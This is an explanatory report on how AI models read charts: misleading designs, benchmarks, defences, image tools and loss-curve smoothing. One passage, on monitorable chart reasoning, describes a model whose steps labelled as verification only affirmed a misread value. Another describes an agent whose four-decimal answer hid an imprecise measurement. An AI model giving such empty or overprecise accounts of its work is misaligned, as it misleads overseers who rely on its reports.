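The stronger prompt barely lowered Claude's score on answerable questions, but the checking agent lowered it by another 23 points. GPT-5's score fell more than Claude's with the prompt and much less with the checker. The systems were better at declining to answer when evidence was absent than when it was degraded or contradictory, in which case they tried to make sense of it. That fits the poor scores on questions with false premises in ChartHal.

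Training can teach a model to decline to answer without any special prompt. Ahmed and colleagues paired each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trained models to decline for the last three. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the share of questions with invalid images that got invented answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The images ranged from X-rays to documents, so results for charts may differ. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the same kind as the right one. In the engineer's case, that would be last week's figure sent in place of this week's.

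Across four runs on the same model that differed only in random seed, the trained model wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of the questions with a valid image. Suppose an engineer asks 1,000 questions, 50 of which the charts can't answer. The model from the best run would needlessly refuse about 33 of the 950 answerable questions, and the model from the worst run about 238. Even if both models caught all 50 unanswerable questions, 60% of the first model's refusals and 17% of the second's would point to a real problem.

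## Charts whose design misleads

A chart can mislead a reader model even when every plotted value is correct. If the engineer's script draws final accuracy as two bars on an axis from 58% to 64%, and this run reached 62% while last week's reached 60%, this run's bar is twice as tall. A model that reads both bars against the axis will correctly report a difference of two percentage points, but one that judges by the bars' relative heights may call it a huge improvement.

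The engineer may have chosen that range only to make the bars easier to tell apart. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) attributes many misleading charts to unintentional design errors. Plotting software contributes too. Matplotlib, a common plotting library, fits the vertical axis of a line plot to the data unless the user sets the limits, so a variation of 0.01 can fill the whole panel.

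### Common designs and the misreadings they invite

The two bars above have a truncated axis, which leaves out part of the range, usually the part next to zero. Truncation exaggerates differences, especially in bar charts, where people expect a bar's length to represent its value.

An inverted axis runs in the opposite direction from usual, so the line slopes down as the quantity rises. This can be sensible, as in a plot of rankings with first place at the top, but anyone who skips the axis labels will read the trend backwards. A dual-axis chart plots two quantities against separate scales on the left and right. Where the lines cross depends on how the designer set the two scales, so a crossing may mean nothing.

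Stretching a panel vertically makes a trend look steeper, and squashing it makes the trend look flatter. Fitting six panels into one figure can distort trends this way by accident. In a 3D pie chart, perspective enlarges the slices at the front. In a bubble chart, software may scale each bubble's radius, rather than its area, with the value, so a value twice as large gets a bubble with four times the area.

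Colours on maps and heatmaps mislead when similar values get very different hues, when different values get nearly the same shade, or when the colours don't follow the order of the values. The wrong chart type can also mislead, as when a line drawn through unordered categories suggests a trend that can't exist.

### VisDeception

*Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, July 2026) introduces VisDeception, a test of how much such designs affect models. It has 800 pairs of charts, with 100 pairs for each of eight kinds of design. Both charts in a pair show the same data, taken from the tables behind ChartQA, but differ in one design choice.

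Each question has seven ordered answer options. For a trend, they run from "strong decrease" to "strong increase". For two bars, the model rates how different the values are. A script computes the correct option from the data table, so both charts have the same correct answer. The questions contain no hint that a chart might mislead. Ten models answered every question, first without a defence and then with the one described below, which gave 32,000 responses.

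Let *G* be the number of the correct option, *O* the model's answer for the honest chart and *M* its answer for the misleading one. Then

Deception Score = average over all pairs of ( |*M* − *G*| − |*O* − *G*| )

If the correct option is 3 and the model answers 4 for the honest chart and 6 for the misleading one, its errors are 1 and 3, so the pair contributes 2. The score ranges from −6 to 6, and a positive score means the misleading designs increased the error.

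Pairing the charts separates the effect of the misleading design from ordinary reading errors. A model whose answer is one option too high on both charts contributes 1 − 1 = 0, because the design didn't make its answer worse. A test using only misleading charts couldn't show whether the design caused an error or the model would have misread the chart anyway.

The team's previous study, *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025), measured only how far answers shifted between the two charts, with no correct answer to compare them with. Answers shifted significantly for all ten models when axes were inverted, for nine when aspect ratios were changed, and for seven when axes were truncated. These shifts don't necessarily mean larger errors. Changing the aspect ratio significantly shifted GPT-4o's answers in both studies, but increased its error in VisDeception by only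 0.02 of an option.

The table gives Deception Scores for four of the ten models, and the average over all ten.

| Design | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.97 | 2.19 | 0.18 | 2.11 | 1.85 |
| Unsuitable chart type | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.80 | 0.57 |
| Bubble size out of proportion | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
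| Truncated axis | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Misleading colours | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Aspect ratio | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Dual axis | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 3D projection | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| All designs | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

Inverted axes caused by far the most error, and account for about half of GPT-4o's overall score. This is partly due to the answer scale, on which a model that reads "moderate increase" as "moderate decrease" is four options off, while one that exaggerates the gap between two bars may be off by only one or two. A score near 2 could therefore mean that a model reversed roughly half the trends and read the rest correctly.

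A low score can mean that a model ignored the chart rather than read it correctly. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, scored exactly 0 on truncated and dual axes, probably because it gave the same answer to both charts in every pair. The score can also hide a real effect. If a model underestimates differences on honest charts, a truncated axis may push its answer up to the correct option, and the pair then counts as an improvement.

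The models in the study are old by now. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the Gemini 2.5 models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score suggests that better models might no longer be misled by these designs.

### Newer models

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in October in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*. They used thirteen models, all newer than those in VisDeception except Claude Haiku 4.5. In each task, a model working as an agent in a web browser opened a dashboard, looked at a chart, chose an action based on it, and entered that action in a form. For example, it might send the region with the highest value for priority review. The test has 140 tasks, each with an honest and a misleading version of the chart.

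On average, the agents chose correctly in 77.4% of tasks with the honest chart and 43.2% with the misleading one. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.0% to 54.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol from 83.6% to 51.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 82.9% to 48.6%. In 689 cases, an agent succeeded with the honest chart and failed with the misleading one. In 616 of these, it chose the wrong action that the design suggested, so most of these failures came from misreading the chart as its design encouraged, rather than from general confusion.

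Accuracy on honest charts did not predict how well a model handled misleading ones. GPT-5.5 scored the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on the honest versions but only 36.4% on the misleading ones. Across the thirteen models, the correlation between accuracy on honest charts and the share of those correct answers that stayed correct on the misleading version was −0.07.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to use a chart to find a city's largest source of water. Groundwater had the tallest bar but was labelled 29.8%, while the shorter surface-water bar was labelled 41.2%. The model first selected groundwater, citing the tallest bar. At the next step, it listed the two printed values and changed its selection before submitting the form.

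These results don't show that current models still fail on inverted axes in particular, because only 19 of the 140 misleading charts have scales that run in an unusual direction. Of the 140, 34 rely on annotations that don't fit the data and 26 on a selective choice of data, neither of which VisDeception covers. Li and colleagues drew their charts mainly from earlier tests of misleading designs, so the drop would be smaller on an ordinary dashboard.

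### Compared with human readers

These designs mislead people too. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 19 models from 2023 and 2024 with published human results on two tests, CALVI and CHARTOM.

| Test | People, honest charts | People, misleading charts | Models, honest charts | Models, misleading charts |
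|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 80% | 39% | 52% | 24% |
| CHARTOM | 89% | 49% | 48% | 22% |

People's scores fell by about 40 points on each test, more than the models' did, but from a much higher starting point. GPT-5, tested later, scored 89.5% on the honest charts in the full collection and 55.9% on the misleading ones. That collection includes 42 real misleading charts with no human score, so it's unclear whether GPT-5 did better than people.

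Some chart designs mislead people more than models, and others do the reverse. People answered only 16.1% of CHARTOM's dual-axis questions correctly, while the 19 models averaged 35.5%. When charts showed values as areas, people scored 91.5% and the models 7.4%. CHARTOM has only eight dual-axis charts and five that use areas, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gaps are large.

Checking a model's summary against the chart is less useful when the chart's design can mislead both the model and the overseer. If the summary describes two quantities as closely linked because their lines overlap on a dual-axis chart, the overseer may look at the chart and agree.

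### Defences

Warning the model is the simplest defence, but it helps only a little. Li and colleagues told six agents that the dashboard might contain a misleading chart and that they should check its axes, scales and labels. Average success on misleading charts rose from 40.8% to 45.6%, though some models got worse. With a longer checklist, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 20 tasks it had previously failed, but failed 17 it had previously got right.

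In their comparison of defences, Tonglet and colleagues went further and told models exactly which flaw the chart had. They also tried five ways of giving three small open models information extracted from the chart. Each cell gives accuracy on misleading charts, then on non-misleading ones.

| Method | Qwen2VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart alone | 22.4 / 48.4 | 24.5 / 56.5 | 23.8 / 57.3 |
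| Chart and warning | 23.1 / 50.8 | 29.4 / 55.7 | 24.5 / 57.3 |
| Chart and extracted axes | 21.7 / 48.4 | 28.0 / 51.6 | 23.8 / 56.5 |
| Chart and extracted table | 28.0 / 50.0 | 21.0 / 46.8 | 25.9 / 50.8 |
| Chart, table and axes | 28.0 / 47.6 | 23.8 / 49.2 | 25.2 / 54.8 |
| Extracted table only | 42.0 / 41.1 | 39.9 / 47.6 | 44.1 / 52.4 |
| Redrawn chart | 32.2 / 46.0 | 39.2 / 53.2 | 25.9 / 52.4 |

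Only the last two methods, which remove the original chart, helped significantly. In the first, the multimodal model turns the chart into a table, and a separate language model answers from the table alone. In the second, the language model uses the table to write code for a new chart with Matplotlib's default settings, and the multimodal model answers from the new chart. When models had both the misleading chart and the correct information, they tended to follow the chart.

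In a sample of 30 misleading charts, the three models extracted the axes correctly on 20 to 25, but still gave the wrong answer on at least 15 of those. Axis errors were most common on axes with irregular tick intervals, where the models tended to invent evenly spaced values. If an axis labels equally spaced ticks 10, 20, 40 and 45, a model might list 10, 20, 30 and 40, which looks normal and no longer shows that the intervals were irregular.

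Table extraction fails on some of the worst designs. InternVL2.5-8B extracted a correct table from 81% of charts with truncated axes, where it only has to line up the tops of the bars with the scale. The rate was 15% for charts with inverted axes, 8% for those with 3D effects and zero for those with dual axes. In one dual-axis chart, it read both lines against the left axis, then switched to the right axis for the final year. Redrawing a chart from such a table produces one that looks clean but shows wrong values. Extracting a table also can't recover data that was selectively left out of the chart.

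These two methods may also be less useful for better models. When a smaller language model answered from tables GPT-5-mini had extracted, GPT-5-mini's scores fell by 9 points on misleading charts and 20 on non-misleading ones. Redrawing the charts raised its scores by about three points on misleading charts and lowered them by about three on non-misleading ones.

In VisDeception, Mahbub and colleagues tested a defence that makes the model describe the chart before answering a question about it. One copy of the model wrote a structured description of the marks, data values, axis ranges and directions, and whether the chart was drawn in 3D. A second copy received both the description and the chart, and answered the question. The researchers never told the model that the chart might mislead, but the description template included an optional field called "visual_warnings", which gave the model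 some hint of this.

This cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's Deception Score from 0.099 to 0.024, which means the designs went from adding about one option of error per ten charts to adding one per forty. GPT-4o improved by more in absolute terms, from 0.502 to 0.255, but still scored 1.35 on inverted axes. Two of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-2B, got slightly worse. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B improved overall but got worse on truncated axes, from 0.15 to 0.30.

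The defence sometimes failed because the description was wrong and the second copy reasoned from bad numbers. In other cases, the description correctly noted an inverted axis, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still answered from the slope of the line. The Deception Score also can't show whether the defence made a model worse at reading honest charts. The score is a difference between two errors, so it would fall in that case too.

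*Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ChartCynics, a system that adds close-up crops of a chart's title, legend and axes. A diagnostic model inspects these crops without seeing the question, so that an early answer can't bias its inspection. It then reports, for example, that the vertical axis starts at 15,000 and that bar heights should be ignored. A final step combines this report with text extracted from the chart.

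On 305 questions about misleading charts, ChartCynics raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 70.5% to 81.3% and reduced the share of questions on which the chart's design misled the model from 19.3% to 9.5%. Crops alone raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 52.1% to 57.4%, but the design misled it exactly as often as before, so the gain came entirely from fewer errors of other kinds.

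Zhang and colleagues also checked whether ChartCynics was too suspicious of honest charts. It answered 94.3% of 122 ordinary questions correctly, against 88.5% for ChartMoE, a specialised chart model. This result is reassuring, but comparing ChartCynics with the same model without the defence would have been a better test.

### Detecting a misleading design

If software could reliably tell which charts mislead, an overseer could apply a defence only to those. Reading ordinary charts well doesn't seem to be enough to identify misleading ones. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, found that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did better than the general public on an ordinary chart-reading test. They then gave the models a list of misleading designs with definitions and asked which ones each chart contained.

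The set included 285 charts from which the researchers had removed the misleading element. Claude still named 250 problems in them, GPT 418 and Gemini 625, or about 0.9 to 2.2 per chart. Some of these complaints may have been fair, since the most common was that the chart was too small, which is a matter of opinion. Claude and GPT wrongly named about as many problems per chart when the misleading element was present, and Gemini slightly fewer.

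Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues built another test of detection, Misviz, from 2,604 real charts, 69% of them misleading. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged whether a chart was misleading 83.5% of the time, and identified the exact set of flaws in 58.8% of the misleading ones. It caught 90.1% of the misleading charts, but its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 31% of the honest ones. If only one chart in twenty were misleading, as might be true of a team's own dashboards, roughly seven of every eight flags would be false alarms. GPT-4.1 did about as well as o3. Half of the GPT-4.1 errors the researchers examined came from misapplying a definition, such as calling a chart "dual axis" because it had several lines.

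The researchers also wrote a linter, a program that checks a chart's axes against fixed rules. On computer-generated charts, where the linter had the true axis data, 99.7% of its flags were correct. It caught only 52.2% of the misleading charts, because its rules cover six of the twelve designs in the test. On real charts, where another model first had to extract the axes from the picture, the linter caught 20.4% of the misleading charts. Only 63.1% of its flags were correct, slightly fewer than if it had flagged charts at random.

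The engineer's script sets the axes of the six-panel figure, so it could pass those settings directly to a linter without anyone having to read the picture. The linter's rule for truncated axes would need to be looser for line plots, because training curves often have an axis that doesn't start at zero.

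## What longer reasoning, image tools and source data correct

A linter can warn the engineer about a truncated axis, but it can't stop a reader model from misreading 62% as 60% on a well-drawn accuracy panel. To reduce such errors, the engineer could let the model reason for longer, give it tools to magnify and measure the figure, or give it the logged numbers. These remedies address different steps in reading a chart, and on some tests their gains differ by a factor of ten.

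### Longer reasoning

Many models have a setting that controls how much reasoning they write before they answer. *Chartography* compares the default setting with a higher one for 12 models, all tested without tools. Eleven scored higher with more reasoning, and the median change was a gain of 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 gained the most, rising from 14.1% to 29.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 39.5% to 45.0%, while Grok 4.5 fell from 17.3% to 16.7%.

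The drop in Grok 4.5's score and the two smallest gains (0.8 and 1.2 points) are within the variation expected from repeated attempts, so it's safer to say that nine models improved and three stayed about the same. The extra reasoning can also be expensive. Some models wrote 20,000 to 30,000 tokens or more per attempt and still scored below cheaper ones.

The visual tokens stay in a model's context as it reasons, so longer reasoning gives it more chances to use them, and it might notice a line it had overlooked. This can help a lot when a task breaks into small steps, as it did when GPT-5.4 had to follow a tightly wound spiral. But longer reasoning can't recover the gap between two lines if the tokens never recorded it.

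Chartography also examines some of the models' reasoning and finds that longer reasoning often preserved a wrong reading, because the model went back over what followed from the misread value without looking at the chart again. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

*ChartR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies how such errors spread. It breaks a complex question about each of 200 charts into 4 to 10 sub-questions and records which ones depend on which. One chart shows participation in five sports: soccer 30%, basketball 25%, baseball 20%, tennis 15% and swimming 10%. The question asks for the difference between the most popular sport and the two least popular combined. A model has to read the values, find the two lowest, add them to get 25%, find the highest, and subtract to get 5 percentage points. If it misreads tennis as 18% but does every later step correctly, it will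 answer 2 percentage points.

The supplement to *ChartR* reports a test of two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in which the researchers replaced the models' answers to earlier sub-questions with the correct ones. This fixed 70% to 95% of the errors in later tasks such as calculations and comparisons. A model that has the correct values no longer needs the chart, so the test mostly measures whether it can do arithmetic on given numbers. The models usually could, so longer reasoning has little to fix in those steps.

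Results on charts without printed values also suggest that models have trouble reading charts, since removing the values makes the reading harder but leaves the calculations the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost between 38 and 55 points on the four accuracy measures in the supplement. GPT-5-mini lost only 4.5 to 11, so this weakness varies widely between models.

Asking a model to check its work may produce only the appearance of a check. In an example from *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), three systems found the right line on a chart, but two read 14% where the line shows 21%. One of those two had learned from worked examples to reason in explicit steps, including steps labelled as verification, but these only affirmed the 14%. The third system, whose training rewarded it for citing the right evidence from the chart, gave 21%. The researchers picked this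 example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how common empty checks are. Still, an overseer shouldn't give much weight to a claim like "I verified this value against the axis" in a model's reasoning.

Charts-of-Thought, an early prompting method by Das, Tarun and Mueller, has the model extract the chart's data in a structured form before it answers. An overseer can then compare the extracted values with the chart, which is useful even if the values are wrong. But the model still has to read those values from the same image.

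### Zooming in

Image tools give the model new views of an image. In the simplest version, the model specifies a rectangle in the image, and software crops that region from the original file, enlarges it and sends it back. *Giving Claude a Zoom Tool for Reading Fine Image Detail* (Yasser and Abrams, 2025) explains how to build such a tool for Anthropic's models and includes test results from July 2026.

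In the demonstration, Claude Fable 5 had to read a line chart of six products' monthly output and say which of two products was higher in month 48. The two lines are about eight pixels apart there, just before they cross. Without the image tool, the model chose the wrong product in 36 of 40 attempts, usually describing the lines as if they had already crossed. With the tool, it was right in all 40.

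The chart was small enough for the model to receive at full size, so the crops added no new detail, but they spread the existing detail over more patches. A gap of eight pixels takes up less than a third of one of Claude's 28-pixel patches. If the model crops a region one tenth as wide and one tenth as high as the chart, the tool enlarges it about nineteen times, and the gap becomes roughly 150 pixels, or more than five patches. When software has shrunk the first image, zooming also recovers lost detail, because the crop comes from the original file.

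Yasser and Abrams designed this chart to show the tool at its best. For a broader test, they ran two models on Chartography's 100 tasks with and without the tool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a similar comparison for three other models, which could crop the image and also run code on it.

| Model | Tools | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Zoom | 13% | 44% |
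| Claude Fable 5 | Zoom | 29% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Crop and code | 17.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Crop and code | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Crop and code | 36.0% | 85.2% |

In Anthropic's runs of *Chartography*, tools raised Opus 5's score by 53.4 points, to 83.0%. The model worked at maximum effort both with and without tools, and Anthropic averaged five runs of each. Surge's leaderboard lists Opus 5 at 27.3% without tools, but Surge ran the test separately, so Anthropic's own score without tools is a more reliable baseline for measuring the gain.

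With tools, Opus 5's failure rate fell by about three quarters, from 70.4% of attempts to 17.0%. Unfamiliarity with the conventions of engineering or medicine is unlikely to have been the main cause of those failures, since a cropping tool doesn't supply that knowledge. The older Opus 4.8 with tools also scored far higher than Mythos 5 without them. On GDP.pdf, a test on professional documents that gives partial credit, the same kind of tools added only 2 to 7 points for these three models, perhaps because those tasks depend less on judging fine positions.

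No model appears in both halves of the table, so the scores don't show how much running code adds to zooming alone. They do suggest that a model has to be fairly capable to use a zoom tool well. With the tool, Fable 5 eliminated about 62% of its failures and Sonnet 5 about 36%. To choose which regions to crop, a model has to recognize where it may have missed something.

The tool raised the average cost of a question from 8 to 95 cents for Fable 5, and from 2 to 64 cents for Sonnet 5, because each crop adds an image and makes the software resend the whole conversation. The engineer would probably pay a dollar for a better answer about last night's run, but a team with thousands of plots a day might not.

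More reasoning is also expensive. When Anthropic varied the effort setting, Opus 5 scored much higher with tools than with reasoning alone, at the same or lower cost.

### Measuring with code

Code can turn the estimate of a height into a calculation. Suppose the model finds that the tick for value *a* lies at pixel row *y*ₐ, the tick for *b* at row *y*_b, and the end of the line at row *y*. The fraction of the way from one tick to the other is

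*f* = (*y*ₐ − *y*) / (*y*ₐ − *y*_b)

and on a linear axis the value is *a* + *f*(*b* − *a*), as before. If the accuracy panel has its 60% tick at row 412 and its 64% tick at row 212, and the line ends at row 310, then *f* is 102/200, or 0.51, and the value is 62.04%. A mistake of one pixel changes the answer by 0.02 points. On a logarithmic axis, the code applies the other formula to the same *f*, which removes the conversion that models often got wrong in PlotGround.

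To find row 310, a script can search the last column of the plot for pixels in the line's colour and average their positions. But the model still has to tell the script which colour to look for and which ticks to use. If it picks last week's lighter blue, the script will give a precise measurement of the wrong line. Code therefore corrects errors in reading values and doing arithmetic, but it relies on the model to match lines with legend entries, and it doesn't affect whether anyone thinks to examine the answer-length panel.

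Tools can also fail, and the model then has to detect the failure. *ChartAgent* includes a manual review of 30 runs of an agent with chart-reading tools. In half of the runs, the reviewers found that the agent had correctly judged a tool's output unsatisfactory and tried to recover. It succeeded in about 70% of those runs, so about 15% of all runs ended in a wrong answer because of a tool failure.

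*ChartEvo* (2026) describes another agent of this kind, including a failure that would be much harder for an overseer to spot. The agent had to read a thin segment of a 3D stacked bar. It found the right segment, but the measuring tool could locate the ends only roughly and returned a range instead of a value. The agent took the midpoint and answered 22.2648 million. The true value was 20.1 million, so the answer was almost 11% too high, and its four decimal places hid how imprecise the measurement was. The range would have been more useful to someone relying on the agent.

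Newer models depend less on these tools. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on Chartography without tools, about what Fable 5 scored with the zoom tool in July. Tools could add at most 27 points to Fable 5.2's score, half of what they added for Opus 5. They may still be worth having, since Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, written for the previous version, recommends that developers add crop and zoom tools when the model's answers about charts miss details.

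### Reading the numbers instead

Source data removes the need to judge positions. PlotGround can measure how much this helps, because each of its figures comes with a data table. Zhang and colleagues reworded 500 of its questions to remove any mention of a figure or table, then gave the questions to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5. The agent always had the text of the paper, along with the figures, the tables or both.

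| What the agent had | Within 5% | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 90.0% | 41¢ | 139 seconds |
| Tables | 97.4% | 11¢ | 51 seconds |
| Both | 98.2% | 12¢ | 51 seconds |

When tables replaced figures, wrong answers fell from 50 to 13 and the cost fell by 72%. Providing both led to only four fewer wrong answers than tables alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

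When the agent had only the figures, it scored 90% and took about 26 turns per question. It repeatedly cropped and enlarged the panel, and in most runs it used code to measure pixel positions. Sonnet 5 had scored 74.4% in PlotGround's main test, where it got one look and no tools. The tools may explain some of the difference, but the agent also had the paper's text and images at a different resolution, so Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly.

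Among the agent's answers within the 5% tolerance, the median error was 0.39% with figures and 0.001% with tables. For the engineer's 62%, an error of 0.39% would be about a quarter of a percentage point. With an error that small, the agent could tell this run from last week's, but it might not be able to separate two runs that ended at 62.0% and 62.2%.

However, the tables in this test were unusually easy to use, because the agent that built the test had rejected any panel where it had to guess which column the researchers had plotted. Such guesswork is common with other people's data. A training log might contain columns named "acc", "acc_val" and "acc_val_ema", and an agent that picks the wrong one will report an exact number for the wrong quantity. A table doesn't prevent this mistake, which is the same kind as following last week's line.

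Giving the agent both figures and tables also didn't lead it to compare them. It opened a table for 492 of the 500 questions and a figure for only 20. This makes sense if the only goal is to find a number, but for the eight figures that disagreed with their deposited data, such an agent would probably report the table's value and never see the discrepancy. An overseer who wants to know whether a published figure matches its data has to ask the agent to compare them.

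### When a chart is better than a table

PlotGround's questions are about single values, for which one would expect a table to work better than a chart. *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, October 2026) tests broader questions with ProbeBench, a set of 200 tasks about business data. Each task has a question and a finding that a good answer should contain. A model scores each answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with that finding.

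The researchers tested the same agents in four setups. In the first, the agents had no tools and saw only the question, a description of the data and its first three rows. In the second, they could run code and read its printed output but could not draw charts. In the third, they saw the charts their code drew but not its printed output. In the fourth, they saw both.

Without tools, scores were very low. Agents that saw only charts did slightly better overall than agents that saw only text. Charts helped more with questions about change over time, patterns and anomalies, while text helped more with looking up numbers, finding specific information and checking whether a condition held.

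This doesn't mean that a model should prefer a picture of someone else's chart to the underlying data. The agents in ProbeBench had the data and drew the charts themselves, so they could choose what to plot, filter out irrelevant rows and redraw a chart that was hard to read. They may also have read some values as text instead of estimating them from the marks. The set-up hid printed output, but an agent could still have its code write an average into a chart's title.

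Agents that could use both often drew no charts. Claude Sonnet 5 drew them in 98 of the 200 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 57, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in only two each. Agents with both options also didn't reliably get the benefit of charts on questions about patterns.

Wang and colleagues then wrote up lessons from earlier runs as notes that agents could consult. On a separate test of report writing, the full set of notes raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy score from 46.6 to 51.2. The notes on when to use charts raised it to 49.3 alone, and the notes on how to analyse data raised it to 50.3 alone. So advice on using charts seems to help a little, but advice on analysing data helped at least as much.

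### Choosing what to give the model

The log is a better input than the chart for most of the engineer's questions. A script can look up the final accuracy, subtract last week's, or find the first step at which the loss fell below 2.0. Finding that step from a picture is especially risky if the curve is nearly flat.

An engineer who asks "Did anything odd happen overnight?" can't name the number to look up. For this kind of question, the ProbeBench results support having the agent plot each quantity from the log in its own large panel, look for spikes and changes of direction, and then return to the log for the exact step and value. The agent should also set the axis ranges itself, so that the plotting software doesn't magnify trivial variation.

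When only an image is available, such as a figure in a paper or a screenshot from another team, crop and code tools help more than longer reasoning with values between ticks or lines that run close together. Longer reasoning helps more when the values are easy to read but the question needs several calculations. The engineer can also ask the model to return the crop, the two ticks and the pixel positions it used along with its answer. Checking those takes a few seconds and would show if the model had measured the wrong line, which the number alone would not.

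## Loss curves and monitoring dashboards

Besides correctly measured values, the engineer needs to know whether last night's run has converged (meaning that further steps would barely help), whether the loss spiked, whether the run is better than last week's, and whether it is about to fail. The answers depend on how well the multimodal model reads the loss panel and on how the plotting software drew it.

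### Reading a loss curve

A language model's training loss at one step is the average of −ln *p* over the text used in that step, measured in nats, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that guesses blindly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%. Every step uses different text, so the raw loss curve jitters even when training goes well. Reward curves come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to raise the scores its answers receive. These curves should therefore rise, and they are usually much noisier than loss curves.

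Suppose the engineer's loss panel is 300 pixels tall and its axis runs from 2 to 11 to fit the whole run. One pixel then covers 0.03 nats. Late in training, when the loss falls by 0.01 nats per thousand steps, the line drops one pixel every 3,000 steps, so it looks flat even though the run is still improving.

A logarithmic step axis has the opposite effect. If it runs from step 10 to step 10,000, the second half of the run takes up only a tenth of the width. If the line still slopes down at the right-hand edge, the loss looks as if it has further to fall, but the run would have to double in length to extend the line by another tenth of the width. Anything that happened in the last 5,000 steps is also compressed and harder to see.

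Even when a loss curve really is flat, training may not have converged. Many runs start with a warmup, during which the learning rate (the scale of each correction) climbs from near zero, and the loss may hardly move until the warmup ends. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, give this as an example of a flat start that need not mean convergence. Many runs also lower the learning rate near the end, which often reduces the loss further. To judge a plateau, an overseer therefore needs the learning-rate schedule, which the loss panel doesn't include.

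Comparing two runs requires even finer reading. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, Zhao and colleagues found that the final losses had a standard deviation of 0.006 nats, so the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.006 × √2, or 0.0085. By that standard, a gap of 0.02 nats between this run and last week's would probably be real, but it is less than one pixel high on the engineer's panel. If each line is two pixels thick, the one drawn last covers most of the other, so a model that reports "no visible difference" has described the picture correctly.

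A better plot would show the difference between the two losses on its own axis. The choice of horizontal axis also affects the comparison. If this run processed twice as much text per step as last week's, comparing them at the same step gives this run an advantage, and comparing them at the same amount of text may change which run has the lower loss.

### How smoothing hides a spike

Teams usually follow these curves on a dashboard. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes two common ones, Weights & Biases and TensorBoard, which plot loss, accuracy and other measurements as training proceeds. Both let the viewer smooth a noisy line. A common method replaces each logged value *x*ₜ with a running average

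*s*ₜ = *β* *s*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*) *x*ₜ

where a *β* closer to 1 gives a smoother line.

Suppose the engineer's run logs its loss every ten steps, and the loss has settled at 2.50 when a single logged value jumps to 5.50, then returns to 2.50. With *β* = 0.99, the smoothed line rises by only 0.01 × 3.00, or 0.03, to 2.53. On the 300-pixel panel, the spike appears one pixel high instead of 100. With *β* = 0.6, the line would rise to 3.70, and the spike would be 40 pixels high and easy to see.

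A longer spike remains visible after smoothing, but its shape is misleading. If the loss stays at 5.50 for 20 logged values, the smoothed line climbs to 2.50 + 3.00 × (1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 3.05. It peaks just as the real loss recovers, then takes another 69 logged values (690 steps) to lose half its height. A reader would report a gentle hump of about half a nat and think the spike lasted much longer than it did.

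Smoothing also makes a falling line lag behind the data by about *β*/(1 − *β*) logged values, or 99 here. If last week's line was smoothed with a different *β*, the two lines lag by different amounts, and part of the gap between them comes from the smoothing.

Plotting software may smooth a curve without anyone choosing it. When a log has more values than the panel has pixels, the software may shorten it by averaging neighbouring values. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) point out in *ViTs*, a paper on finding anomalies in plots, that such averaging can flatten sharp peaks. Even if a spike reaches the image, the model reading the chart may smooth it away, as the models that turned whole charts into tables tended to do. A one-line script that finds the largest jump in the raw log avoids both problems.

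In a plot of gradient norm, a single spike to 400 stretches a linear vertical axis so far that ordinary values between 0.5 and 2 merge into a line along the bottom, hiding any smaller spikes. A logarithmic axis keeps both the large spike and the ordinary values visible.

An overseer who learns of a spike still has to decide whether it matters. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) examined 84 small language models, most of which saw their training data in a deliberate order. The best of them had worse loss spikes than several weaker ones. Across all 84, the researchers found no significant link between unstable loss and smaller gains on later tests. This result may not carry over to ordinary training, where spikes more often indicate a problem. When the data is in a fixed order, a spike may only mean that the model has reached harder text. Still, a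 report that the loss spiked shouldn't be enough to stop a run.

### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

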